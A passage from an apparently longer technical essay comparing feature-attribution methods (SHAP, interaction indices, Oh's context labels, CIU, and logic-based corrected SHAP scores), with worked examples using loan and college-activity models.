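The weight μ(S) is (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ], where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the regression must fit them exactly, which gives efficiency. With one term per feature, the same regression produces SHAP values. Tsai and colleagues prove that this weighting gives the only index defined by such a regression that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-player rule and efficiency.

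Readers can check the fit by hand for the product of three features. The last column shows the value each explanation implies when only two features are known, a case in which the true value is 0.

| Method | Per feature | Per pair | All three | Total | Implied v for two known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1/3 | – | – | 1 | 2/3 |
| n-Shapley, order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 | 1/6 |
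| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 | 1/6 |
| Möbius decomposition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All five totals are correct, but only the Möbius decomposition describes the model exactly. The order-two explanations each use their own convention to express a three-way effect in terms of pairs and single features. Shapley-Taylor keeps the single-feature terms easy to interpret, while Faith-Shap gives a better overall fit. n-Shapley and Faith-Shap agree here but differ when the model multiplies four features. At order two, n-Shapley then gives 1/3 per pair and −1/4 per feature, and Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

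The choice of index can determine whether an explanation contains any interactions at all. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are present, and we want to explain its output when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single features, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider reasonable for a majority rule. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley give 1/3 to each feature and nothing to pairs. For any two features, the derivative is +1 when the third is absent, because both are needed for an output of 1, and −1 when the third is present, because either one is enough. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley weight these two cases equally, so the effects cancel, while Shapley-Taylor gives the first case twice the weight of the second.

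Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for measuring each single feature's effect only when it is added to the empty coalition. They imagine a task for up to 11 people that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair lowers the team's output by 0.1 because the two may not cooperate. One person alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives individuals 0 and has to give each pair +0.1, as if pairs helped. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the task's actual values of 1 and −0.1. If each pair lowers output by 0.2 instead, the full team of 11 produces 0 and every Shapley-Taylor term is 0, although a team of five would produce 3.

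Dhamdhere and colleagues give a counterexample where Shapley-Taylor gives the more natural answer. The output is x1 + x2 + x3 + c × x1 × x2 × x3, again at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1, its coefficient in the formula, and each pair c/3. SHAP interaction values give each pair c/2, which leaves each feature a main effect of 1 − c/6. (Their paper gives 1 − c/3, but the terms then don't sum to the output.) With c = 12, SHAP interaction values give each feature a main effect of −1, even though each feature adds 1 by itself.

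### Additive models and the full list

These disagreements disappear when the explanation covers interactions as large as those in the model. A generalised additive model of order n is a sum of functions that each take at most n features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has this form and the explanation lists groups of up to n features, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same terms, and these terms reconstruct the model as such a sum. The result holds for standard SHAP's way of filling in absent features even if the features are correlated, but for the conditional version of v it requires independent features.

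SHAP values are enough for models of order one, which have no interactions between features. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on such a model, trained on US census data about travel. For the feature they plotted, SHAP values from the standard software lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned. SHAP can therefore describe even a sharply nonlinear model faithfully, provided each feature affects the output separately.

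At full order, where n equals the number of features d, every model has this form and n-Shapley values become the Möbius decomposition, so each joint effect has its own term. In Bordt and von Luxburg's example of a classifier that predicts income, SHAP gave people of the same age widely different scores for age. These differences shrank as the order rose, and at full order the term for age depended only on age.

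Reporting every interaction among d features takes 2^d terms, one for each coalition. An order-two explanation, which covers only single features and pairs, is much shorter, with 210 terms for 20 features and 465 for 30. But it again requires a convention for dividing higher-order interactions among the terms that remain.

Even the full list of terms depends on the reference data. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each admissible value function v corresponds to exactly one decomposition of the model, so a different v gives different terms. Raising the share of 1s in Case A's reference data to 90 per cent, as before, lowers the two own terms from 0.25 to 0.01 and changes the joint term from −0.25 to −0.01. Listing interactions adds detail but does not settle which comparison the explanation should make.

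### Changing the scale so that effects add up

Some interactions arise from the scale used to measure the payoff. Suppose two features are worth 3 and 4 separately and 5 together. The interaction term is −2, and the Shapley values are 2 and 3. If we square the payoffs, the interaction disappears, because 3² + 4² = 5².

Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, turns this idea into a method called Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression. It looks for a rescaling T and feature scores βⱼ such that

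T(v(S)) ≈ sum over j in S of T(βⱼ)

The user doesn't have to know the formula for T, which only has to preserve the order of the payoffs. The algorithm alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing curve to the current sums of scores and updating the scores, keeping only the largest ones up to a limit the user sets. The result is a short list with one score per feature, plus a curve that converts between the two scales.

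The method explains a model's overall performance, not a single prediction. Its v(S) might be the R² that a model achieves with only the features in S. In simulations with 15 features, the fitted curve bent more sharply as the correlation between features grew. It also curved when the features were independent and only two of them mattered. Standard Shapley values computed from R² therefore summarise a payoff that often isn't additive, even for simple linear regressions.

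A prostate cancer dataset shows how much this can change a ranking. The model predicted tumour volume from eight clinical variables. Standard Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third, with more than 10 per cent of the total importance, while the new method gave it almost none. To support the lower score, She notes that two standard criteria for choosing variables drop this one and that its p-value in the full model is 0.6. But these checks measure what the variable adds once the others are in the model. A Shapley value also counts what the variable explains when the others are absent, so the checks don't show that the higher score was a mistake.

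Rescaling can't remove every interaction. In the product of three features, every coalition except the full one has value 0, and the rescaling T must map 0 to 0. For the rescaled values to be additive, each feature's score would have to be 0, but then the scores could not sum to the positive value of the full coalition. The method works better for features whose effects overlap smoothly, such as correlated predictors, than for features that matter only in combination.

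### Attributing the attributions

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) apply Shapley's rule a second time, to the attributions themselves. To explain feature i's score, they recompute it with different subsets of the other features set to a baseline. The recomputed scores form the value function of a new game whose players are the other features. Feature j's Shapley value in that game is its meta-attribution, which measures j's influence on i's score. Feature i's individual effect is its score when every other feature is at the baseline. This effect and the meta-attributions add up to i's original score.

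In the OR model at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the SHAP value of x1 is 1 when x2 is at the baseline and 1/2 when x2 has its actual value. The individual effect of x1 is therefore 1, and the influence of x2 on x1 is −1/2. A reader can see that x1 would have been enough by itself and that x2 halves its credit. In the product of three features, x1's score of 1/3 consists of an individual effect of 0 and an influence of 1/6 from each of the other two.

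This presentation adds no new quantities when applied to SHAP. Baniecki and colleagues prove that its individual effects equal those of the order-two Shapley-Taylor index and that each pair's two meta-attributions sum to the pair's Shapley-Taylor term. The influence of feature j on feature i always equals the influence of i on j.

Interactions between features have a direction only under attribution methods other than SHAP. For the model x1 + x1 × x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 4/3 and x2 a score of 2/3. The influence of x2 on x1's score is 1/3, while the influence of x1 on x2's score is 2/3. This difference arises from how integrated gradients divides the joint term and is not evidence that one feature causes the other to matter.

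The approach's main advantage is that it works with methods that rely on a network's internal signals, such as attention weights. Baniecki and colleagues tested it on models that match images with captions. They combined four pictures into a grid and measured how much of an explanation linked each word to the right picture. Random guessing would score 0.25. When the caption named all four objects, an attention-based method scored 0.25 on the CLIP model, and its meta-attributions scored 0.90. Two existing methods for interactions scored 0.79 and 0.86. The evidence for language models is weaker, and Baniecki and colleagues describe it as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

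### Are the lists too long to read?

Baniecki and colleagues concede that explanations with interactions place a greater burden on the user. This is the main practical objection to the view, since few loan applicants could use 210 terms. Supporters of the view can reply that real models often have only a few large interactions, so an explanation could list those and omit the rest.

Some evidence supports this reply. In the mortality model, the interaction between blood pressure and age alone explained most of the variation in the scores for blood pressure. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four small datasets and found that additive models without interactions predicted fairly well, although on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. Many prediction tasks may therefore need few interactions.

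But an explanation has to describe the trained model, which may contain more interactions than the task needs. In the same comparison, a random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a case from the most similar stored examples, had very high degrees of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

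Work on models of molecules offers indirect support. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) trains a compact substitute for the value function, structured like the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds. With as few as 50 evaluations of the original model, the substitute produced Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones, where 1 means the scores are proportional. The joint effects in these models evidently have a simple structure, at least as far as it affects Shapley values. Methods such as ProxySPEX look for a small number of interactions in language models.

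A model with a simple structure can still have a long list of interactions. The model (1 + x1) × (1 + x2) × … × (1 + x20) fits on one line, but at an input of all ones with a zero baseline, each of its 1,048,576 Möbius terms equals 1, so no small group of terms stands out. The nearest-neighbour classifier raises the same difficulty for the view that interactions must be reported. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain its prediction by showing the few stored examples that produced it, even though a list of its interactions would be very long.

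## The view that an explanation must say how each feature acts

The job has the same SHAP value and the same joint term with the guarantor in Cases A and B, but its role differs. In Case A, either qualification is enough, so the applicant could resign and still qualify through the guarantor. In Case B, the bank requires both, so the job has no effect while the guarantor is missing, but the applicant will need it to qualify once they have a guarantor.

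People who hold this view agree that interactions matter, but think a reader most needs to know whether the other features left a feature's effect unchanged, amplified it, made it unnecessary, switched it off or reversed it. They think the size and sign of an interaction leave this out. *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (2020) gives an everyday example of switching off, in which outdoor temperature matters a great deal to a person's comfort until that person goes indoors. Some interaction scores omit even the sign, such as the one Massi (2026) proposes in *IMEX*, which is an absolute value.

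A reader with the full list of Möbius terms could tell the two cases apart by the guarantor's own term, but would have to know to check the guarantor. A model with 20 features has 19 candidates. Oh's method gives each feature a label without this search.

### Four versions of the input

Localised case-based feature importance adapts an earlier method that was designed for whole datasets. The earlier method sorted correctly classified cases into four groups: those where only the feature being assessed was enough for a correct prediction, only the remaining features were enough, either was enough, or both were needed together. The local version applies the same idea to the model's numerical output for one case.

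For a feature i and a row of reference data, it runs the model on four inputs:

- the case itself
- the case with feature i taken from the reference row
- the reference row with feature i taken from the case
- the reference row itself

Averaging the outputs over many reference rows gives four values of v, and their differences are the quantities the method needs:

standalone effect: a = v({i}) − v(∅)

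in-context effect: b = v(all features) − v(all except i)

remaining-feature effect: c = v(all except i) − v(∅)

interaction effect: d = b − a

The standalone effect is what feature i contributes when it comes first in a Shapley ordering, and the in-context effect is what it contributes when it comes last. SHAP averages these two contributions with those from all the positions in between. With only two features, there are no positions in between, so the SHAP value is (a + b) / 2, which is why the job scores 0.125 in both cases.

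| Feature and case | Standalone | In-context | Remaining features | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, Case A (OR at 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | redundant |
| Job, Case B (AND at 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | gated |
| Guarantor, Case B | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | amplified |
| Job, AND at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | amplified |

For the job, Cases A and B differ only in the remaining-feature effect. In Case A, knowing that there is a guarantor raises the expected output by 0.25, as much as the job alone would have raised it. In Case B, knowing that there is no guarantor lowers the expected output by 0.25, so nothing replaces the job's lost effect.

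### Six rules, applied in order

The labels depend on two thresholds. The threshold τ is the smallest effect that the user regards as relevant, and Oh sets it by default to a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over the reference data. The threshold κ, 0.1 by default, sets how large an interaction must be relative to the feature's other effects. A feature gets the first label whose condition it meets:

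1. **Inactive:** neither a nor b is larger than τ in size.
2. **Standalone:** d is no larger in size than τ, or no larger than κ times the larger of a and b.
3. **Reversed:** a and b are both larger than τ in size and have opposite signs.
4. **Amplified:** b is larger in size than a.
5. **Redundant:** c has the same sign as a and is at least half the size of d.
6. **Gated:** none of the above.

In Cases A and B the standard deviation is 0.43, so τ is 0.043. The job meets none of the first four conditions in either case. It meets the fifth in Case A, where c is 0.25 and half of d is 0.125. In Case B, c has the wrong sign, so the only remaining label for the job is "gated". The missing guarantor in Case B is amplified, because its absence counts twice as much against an applicant with a job as against an applicant about whom the bank knows nothing else.

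The labels also distinguish the two banks that approve an applicant with both qualifications. The job is "redundant" at the bank that accepts either qualification and "amplified" at the bank that requires both. In the earlier model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, each condition is "reversed" because its standalone effect is 1 and its in-context effect is −1.

The sign of the interaction effect is not enough to show how each feature acts. For a term k × x1 × x2 with independent features, the interaction effect is k(x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2), where μ1 and μ2 are the features' averages. Even if k is negative, the effect is positive whenever one feature is above its average and the other is below.

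Models made of decision trees are harder to label because their output changes in steps, so a single reference row can suggest an interaction where the underlying relationship has none. When Oh applied the rules to each row and took the majority label, only 42 to 52 per cent of labels on trained models matched those on the true function. The final method therefore applies the rules to averages. It resamples the reference rows 300 times, reports the most frequent label, and gives its frequency as a measure of confidence. It also treats an effect as zero if its 95 per cent interval includes zero.

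### Tests on functions with known logic

Oh's tests on artificial data use functions whose interactions are known. Each test runs once on the true function and again on models trained on noisy samples from it (a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees). Errors on the true function must come from the explanation method, while those on a trained model may also come from interactions the model learned by mistake.

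One experiment tested whether the method finds the pairs of features that interact. It used functions of eight features, including one with two separate interactions and one where an interaction appears only when a third feature is high. Oh scores each pair by its interaction effect, with every other feature held at its actual value. For a function with k interacting pairs, Oh measured the share of true pairs among the k highest-scoring pairs. This share was 0.998 on the true functions. On the trained models it was 0.86 to 0.91, slightly worse than the 0.91 to 0.95 for n-Shapley values and SHAP interaction values. Oh doesn't claim that the method finds interactions better than these existing indices.

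The more relevant experiment tested whether the labels identify how a feature acts. Oh took the correct labels from the functions, not from the six rules. For example, x1 in an OR function is redundant when both features are active, and x1 in 2x1 − 3x1x2 is reversed when x2 is above 0.8. For comparison, Oh also derived labels from n-Shapley values in several ways.

| Method | Redundant | Gated | All labels |
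|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Own and pair terms only | 0 | 0 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Oh's rules applied to n-Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.84–0.86 |
| The same, but using only the sign of the remaining features' effect | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Own and pair terms, plus the sign of the known partner's term | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91–0.94 |

A guess between "redundant" and "gated" would have been right about half the time, so the zeros must mean that this procedure gave no answer rather than wrong answers. They confirm on trained models what the arithmetic of Cases A and B already proves.

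The n-Shapley rows that use the remaining features are more informative, because they show that Shapley values already contain most of what the labels require. Someone who has computed n-Shapley values can add up the terms of all the other features, apply Oh's rules, and do about as well as with the new method. This works less well with SHAP interaction values computed for trees, where only 40 per cent of reversed cases were correct. Oh concludes that the main contribution is the rules, which can be applied on top of other methods. This weakens the claim that SHAP needs a replacement, but supports the claim that its usual output omits something useful.

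In a wider test with eight kinds of function, labels on the trained models matched those on the true functions 95 per cent of the time. The "reversed" label was less reliable, and the random forest recovered only 80 per cent of such cases. The labels also described how the model used the features more than they described the data. When Oh gave the models two nearly identical features, they relied mainly on one, and the copy that XGBoost used less was labelled "inactive" in 72 per cent of cases. That label reflects how little the model used the second copy, although the two were redundant in the data.

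### Equal SHAP values with different labels

Whether the labels matter in practice depends on how often features with similar SHAP values have different labels. Oh trained random forests on four real datasets (medical insurance, wine quality, California house prices and bike rentals) and explained 60 predictions from each. Oh counted two SHAP values as nearly equal if they came from the same dataset, had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent. The share of such pairs with different labels ranged from 45 per cent (insurance) to 57 per cent (California housing).

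In two wines, for instance, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175. Its interaction effect was 0.008 in one, which made it standalone, and 0.078 in the other, which made it amplified. These percentages cover only the clearer cases, the 812 of 3,360 labels that remained after Oh left out inactive features and labels with a confidence below 0.8.

Oh then trained a classifier to predict the label from SHAP's output. With the SHAP value alone, it was right 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than always choosing the most common label (47 per cent). Adding the feature's main effect and its total interaction raised this to 76 per cent. But with these three numbers, the classifier correctly distinguished redundant features from gated ones only 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the sum of the other features' SHAP values raised this to 96 per cent.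 A SHAP chart already shows the scores needed for that sum, but few readers would know to compute it or what to compare it with.

In the insurance data, smoking had a standalone effect of about $18,800 on a smoker's predicted medical charge. The interaction effect averaged +$7,198 among smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 among other smokers. Together, these effects added roughly $26,000 to the prediction for obese smokers and $10,000 for the rest. In the pairwise scores, smoking's average interaction with body-mass index was almost four times that of the next pair. The figures for obese smokers come from only seven people.

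Oh reports that the in-context effect of smoking correlates at 0.96 with the change in the prediction when smoking status is flipped, and presents this as an independent check. The check is weaker than it sounds because smoking status has only two values, so replacing it with a value from the reference data either leaves it unchanged or flips it. The in-context effect therefore equals the effect of flipping multiplied by the share of reference people with the other status, which makes a high correlation unsurprising. An earlier version of the work reported a standalone effect of smoking near zero, an error Oh traces to a rule that credited a feature only if that feature alone matched the full model's accuracy.

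How often context matters varies with the data. Across six kinds of model, interactions were active for 78 to 90 per cent of features and cases in the California housing data, where location features act jointly. The figure was 7 to 17 per cent in data on adult incomes and on house prices in Ames, Iowa. For many features in these two datasets, the label would add little to the score.

The extra detail doesn't improve the ranking of features either. When Oh replaced the top-ranked features in the insurance data with reference values, predictions changed by an average of $8,113 with the ranking from in-context effects, $8,027 with the ranking from SHAP, and $5,075 with a random ranking.

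### Importance, utility and influence

Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which Kary Främling introduced in the 1990s, describes how a feature acts with two numbers instead of a label. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, defines them by varying one feature over its possible values while all the others keep theirs:

importance = (highest output − lowest output) / (the model's whole output range)

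utility = (current output − lowest output) / (highest output − lowest output)

Importance is the share of the model's output range that varying the feature covers in this case. Utility is 1 if the feature's current value gives the highest output that varying it can reach, and 0 if it gives the lowest.

In Case B the guarantor has an importance of 1 and a utility of 0, which means that finding one would reverse the refusal. The job has an importance of 0, since the bank refuses the applicant with or without it. In Case A both features have an importance of 0, because removing either one leaves the output at 1. Utility is then 0 divided by 0, and Främling's table for the OR function lists it as undefined.

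CIU therefore doesn't distinguish the redundant job from the gated one. Its result for Case A also repeats the "1 OR 1" failure that led Štrumbelj and Kononenko to Shapley values. Främling's solution is to compute importance for groups of features. Job and guarantor together have an importance of 1 and a utility of 1. But someone has to choose the groups, and in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, Främling (2024) used common-sense knowledge to define groups such as "garage" and "house condition" for a house-price model with 80 features. Such groups make a long explanation readable, but they would not reveal that a feature has an unexpected substitute in another group.

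Främling (2023) mainly criticizes SHAP for measuring influence and not importance. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* illustrates the difference with a student's average grade. The credits for each course determine its importance, and the grade obtained determines its utility. A course has a positive or negative influence only relative to a baseline, such as the average grades of other students. SHAP also relies on a baseline.

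The difference is clearest for an average case. Främling used the function 0.4x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3 + 0.1x4, with each feature between 0 and 1, and explained the prediction for an input where every feature was 0.5. All four SHAP values should be zero, because every feature has its average value. Over 50 runs, the estimated SHAP values scattered around zero and their signs changed from one run to the next, but a bar chart scaled to fit them would make them look like real effects. By contrast, the importances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and every utility is 0.5. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (2023) points out that any feature with an average value tends to get a small influence score, however important it is, even if the other features are not average.

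A defender of SHAP can answer that zero is correct, because SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and this prediction doesn't. Främling's example shows that asking about this difference is a poor question for someone who wants to know what the model relies on. That is compatible with the view that the question SHAP answers must be stated.

CIU needs no comparison group, but it does need a range for each feature. For the lender whose score is 2 × income + savings and the applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1, income has an importance of 0.67 and a utility of 0.6 if both features can range from 0 to 5. If the range for income instead comes from training data in which one person has an income of 50, income's importance rises to 0.95 and its utility falls to 0.06, even though the applicant and the model are the same. A single extreme value can set the maximum of a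 range, but it has little effect on an average over many reference cases.

Tests of CIU against SHAP have given mixed results. In *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021) found that the two methods gave similar explanations for a flower and for a house in Boston, but different ones for an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, whom the model gave a 61 per cent chance of survival. They concluded that SHAP greatly overestimated the effect of his age, judging by a graph of the model's output as age varies and everything else stays fixed. CIU's values are calculated from that same graph, whereas SHAP also averages over cases where the other features change, so the test favoured CIU.

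### Redundancy across a whole dataset

Data scientists often want to know how two features relate across all predictions, for example to decide whether they can drop one. Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, answer this by treating a feature's SHAP values for all cases as one long vector. They split this vector into three perpendicular parts relative to another feature:

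- **Synergy** is the part that points in the same direction as the vector of the pair's interaction values.
- **Redundancy** is the part of the remainder that points in the same direction as the other feature's remainder.
- **Independence** is what is left.

The squared lengths of the parts, divided by that of the whole vector, add up to 100 per cent.

Ittner and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial cases with five features. The model multiplied a wave in x1 by a wave in the average of x2 and x3, which were identical, and added x4 and x5. The method gave 100 per cent redundancy between x2 and x3 and full independence for x4 and x5. All of x1's contribution was synergy with x2, but only 79 per cent of x2's was synergy with x1. They attribute the difference to x3 duplicating x2.

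Ittner and colleagues' method uses "redundant" in a different sense from Oh's labels. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two copies of the same feature. The copies' standard SHAP values rise and fall together across the dataset, so the method counts them as redundant. Yet changing either copy alone would change the prediction, and Oh's rules would label both of them standalone. The global measure helps with choosing features for a new model because it detects overlapping information. For someone affected by one of the existing model's decisions, it matters more whether one feature can substitute for another inside that model, which is what Oh's label detects.

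### Where the labels are vulnerable

A small change in the reference data can change a feature's label. In the version of Case A where 90 per cent of the reference data have each qualification, the job's standalone effect is 0.01 and τ is 0.00995, so the effect is just large enough for the job to count as redundant. If the share rises to 91 per cent, the effect falls to 0.0081 and τ to 0.0090, and the job is labelled inactive. The job's SHAP value would fall only slightly.

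In Oh's robustness test, agreement between labels on trained models and those on the true functions depended on τ but hardly at all on κ. Labels matched 60 to 70 per cent of the time with τ at 0.01 standard deviations, 95 per cent at 0.1 and 97 per cent at 0.2. A threshold high enough to make every feature inactive would produce perfect agreement, so these results don't prove that a high threshold is better. Oh recommends reporting τ and the confidence with each label. The confidence is useful because it averaged 0.98 for correct labels and 0.78 for incorrect ones. CIU can report its numbers without such a threshold, but it needs one for verbal descriptions such as "high importance".

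Another objection is that in-context effects don't add up to the prediction. In Case A the output is 0.25 above average, but the in-context effects of job and guarantor are both 0. In Case B the output is 0.25 below average, but the in-context effects sum to −0.5. They therefore can't be used for any purpose that requires dividing a total, such as itemising an insurance premium. However, each feature's in-context effect and its remaining-feature effect do add up to the whole difference from the average. A developer can also show SHAP values for the shares, with labels beside them, as Oh recommends.

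It is not known whether people understand the labels. Oh ran no user study but proposes one to test whether labels help people anticipate a model's behaviour and answer "what if" questions. For CIU, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that empirical studies found its explanations easier to interpret, while Främling's 2024 paper still listed user studies comparing it with other methods as future work. A word such as "gated" doesn't name the feature responsible, though it looks easier to use than a table of interaction terms. An applicant who learns only that the job is gated still doesn't know to look for a guarantor, because identifying that feature requires the pairwise scores. Computing the effects for every feature took 1.4 to 15 times as long as an approximate version of SHAP that works with any model, so Oh suggests using the method only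 for selected predictions.

The most basic limitation comes from using only the first and last steps of the Shapley orderings. Suppose the earlier model, which outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are present, is given a case with all three, and the only reference case has none. Adding one feature to the reference case leaves the output at 0, and removing one from the actual case leaves it at 1 because two remain. Both effects are 0 for every feature, so all three count as inactive at any threshold, although together they moved the output from 0 to 1. With more varied reference data, the features regain a standalone effect and count as redundant. SHAP gives each feature 1/3 even with the single reference case, because it also counts the step from one feature to two.

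## The view that attributions must agree with logical sufficiency

The job in Case B scores 0.125 although the bank would refuse the applicant with or without it. Oh keeps that score and adds the label "gated" as a warning. Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues want to replace the score. They hold that a feature should score zero if and only if it plays no part in fixing the decision. SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that plays no part and a zero to one that does.

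Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, test SHAP scores against explanations defined in logic, which use no averages or reference data. The central concept is the sufficient set, a set of features whose values determine the prediction whatever values the other features take.

An abductive explanation, or minimal sufficient set, shows why the model made its prediction and works as a rule. In Case B the rule is "no guarantor, so refuse". A contrastive explanation shows why the model did not make a different prediction. It is a set of features that could change the prediction if they varied while all the others kept their values, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing this property. One case can have several contrastive explanations of different sizes.

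| Model and input | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (OR at 1, 1) | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} | both |
| Case B (AND at 1, 0) | {x2} | {x2} | x2 |
| AND at (1, 1) | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | both |

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. To guarantee an outcome, one must hold fixed at least one feature from every set whose change could overturn it, so each abductive explanation is a minimal set that overlaps with every contrastive one, and vice versa. Both kinds therefore involve the same features, and a full list of either identifies the relevant ones.

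Marques-Silva and Huang give three reasons for leaving irrelevant features out of an explanation. First, simpler explanations are better. Second, if explanations did not have to be minimal, the full list of features would explain every prediction. Third, once the features in any abductive explanation are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

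Their main example is a small college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model's inputs are whether the student is an honours student, whether the household is urban, and whether the field is humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for humanities and sciences students.

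Consider an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. The prediction is 1, and honours status alone guarantees it. Only a change in honours status could alter it. If all twelve combinations of features are equally likely, the SHAP score for honours status comes from four steps:

| Already known | v before adding honours status | v after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
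| nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| household | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| field | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| household and field | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes are −5/36, −4/36, +3/36 and +6/36, which add up to 0. The urban household scores 0.08 and the field of study −0.5, although neither could have changed the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Huang then alter the model only for arts students who are not on the honours programme, replacing the predictions 4 and 7 with 2 and 3. Honours students still get a 1, for the same reason as before. But honours status now scores 0.28, the field −0.22 and the household 0.03, so honours status moves from last in the ranking to first. A comparison with the average student has to reflect this change because the average includes those arts students, even though they have no bearing on what determined this student's prediction.

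To find out how common such conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In more than 99 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature could have a nonzero score. In more than 55 per cent, an irrelevant feature could outscore a relevant one, and in 1.9 per cent it could have the largest score of all. In none did every relevant feature score zero while every irrelevant feature had a nonzero score, as in the college example. Trained models are not a random sample of these functions, so the percentages don't carry over to them.

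### Regression and continuous models

The college example could be called artificial because it treats classes as numbers and has only a few possible outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) addresses this objection with a family of regression models. Each model outputs 1 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1 − 6k if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2k if x2 = 1, where k is any number except zero.

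For the input (1, 1), v is 1 − k with nothing known, 1 with x1 known, 1 + k with x2 known, and 1 with both known. Adding x1 first raises v by k, and adding it second lowers v by k, so x1 scores 0. Feature x2 scores k, which can be arbitrarily large, even though x1 = 1 alone determines the output.

Létoffé and colleagues next construct a model whose two inputs can take any value between 0 and 2, and which has the same four values of v. This model is Lipschitz continuous, so there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its inputs change. Developers often want this property because it makes a model less sensitive to small disturbances. The scores are again 0 and k. They also outline how to smooth the model so that it can be differentiated any number of times and still has those scores. The conflict therefore does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

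Choosing an explicit reference case doesn't remove the conflict with logical sufficiency either. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) consider a model that outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and 2 × x2 otherwise. With (0, 0) as the only reference case, SHAP again gives x1 a score of 0 for the input (1, 1), and x2 a score of 1, even though x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output.

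Regression creates a difficulty for the logical approach, because someone has to decide when two numerical outputs count as the same. The definition treats outputs as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ, so relevance depends on a threshold, as Oh's labels do. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* applies the definition with δ = 0.5 to the model above with k = 1/4, whose outputs are −1/2, 1 and 3/2. Taken literally, the definition then makes 1 and 3/2 the same prediction, so x2 = 1 is also sufficient and both features are relevant. The paper's conclusion that only x1 is relevant holds only if δ is below 0.5.

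### Paying for sufficiency

Marques-Silva and Huang trace the misleading scores to two features of the method: it counts contributions to every coalition, and it takes the numerical values of the classes into account. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the Shapley formula can stay and the value function has to go. Their replacement is a game with two possible payoffs:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

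The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit when adding it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one.

In Case B, the guarantor's absence makes the set of features sufficient in both orders, so the job scores 0 and the guarantor scores 1. In Case A, whichever feature comes first is sufficient, so each scores 1/2. In the college example, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0.

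Létoffé and colleagues call the results corrected SHAP scores and prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering the classes does not change the scores, which also work for classes with no numerical order. They also do not depend on how common each input is. In Case A, making both qualifications common in the reference data shrank the SHAP values, but the corrected scores would remain at 1/2.

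Despite these gains, the new scores lose three properties of SHAP scores. They add up to 1 rather than to the difference between the prediction and an average, so they can't divide up an insurance premium. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. And one can no longer average the trees' scores to get a random forest's scores. The Shapley formula is still linear in v, but the forest's new value function is not the average of its trees' value functions.

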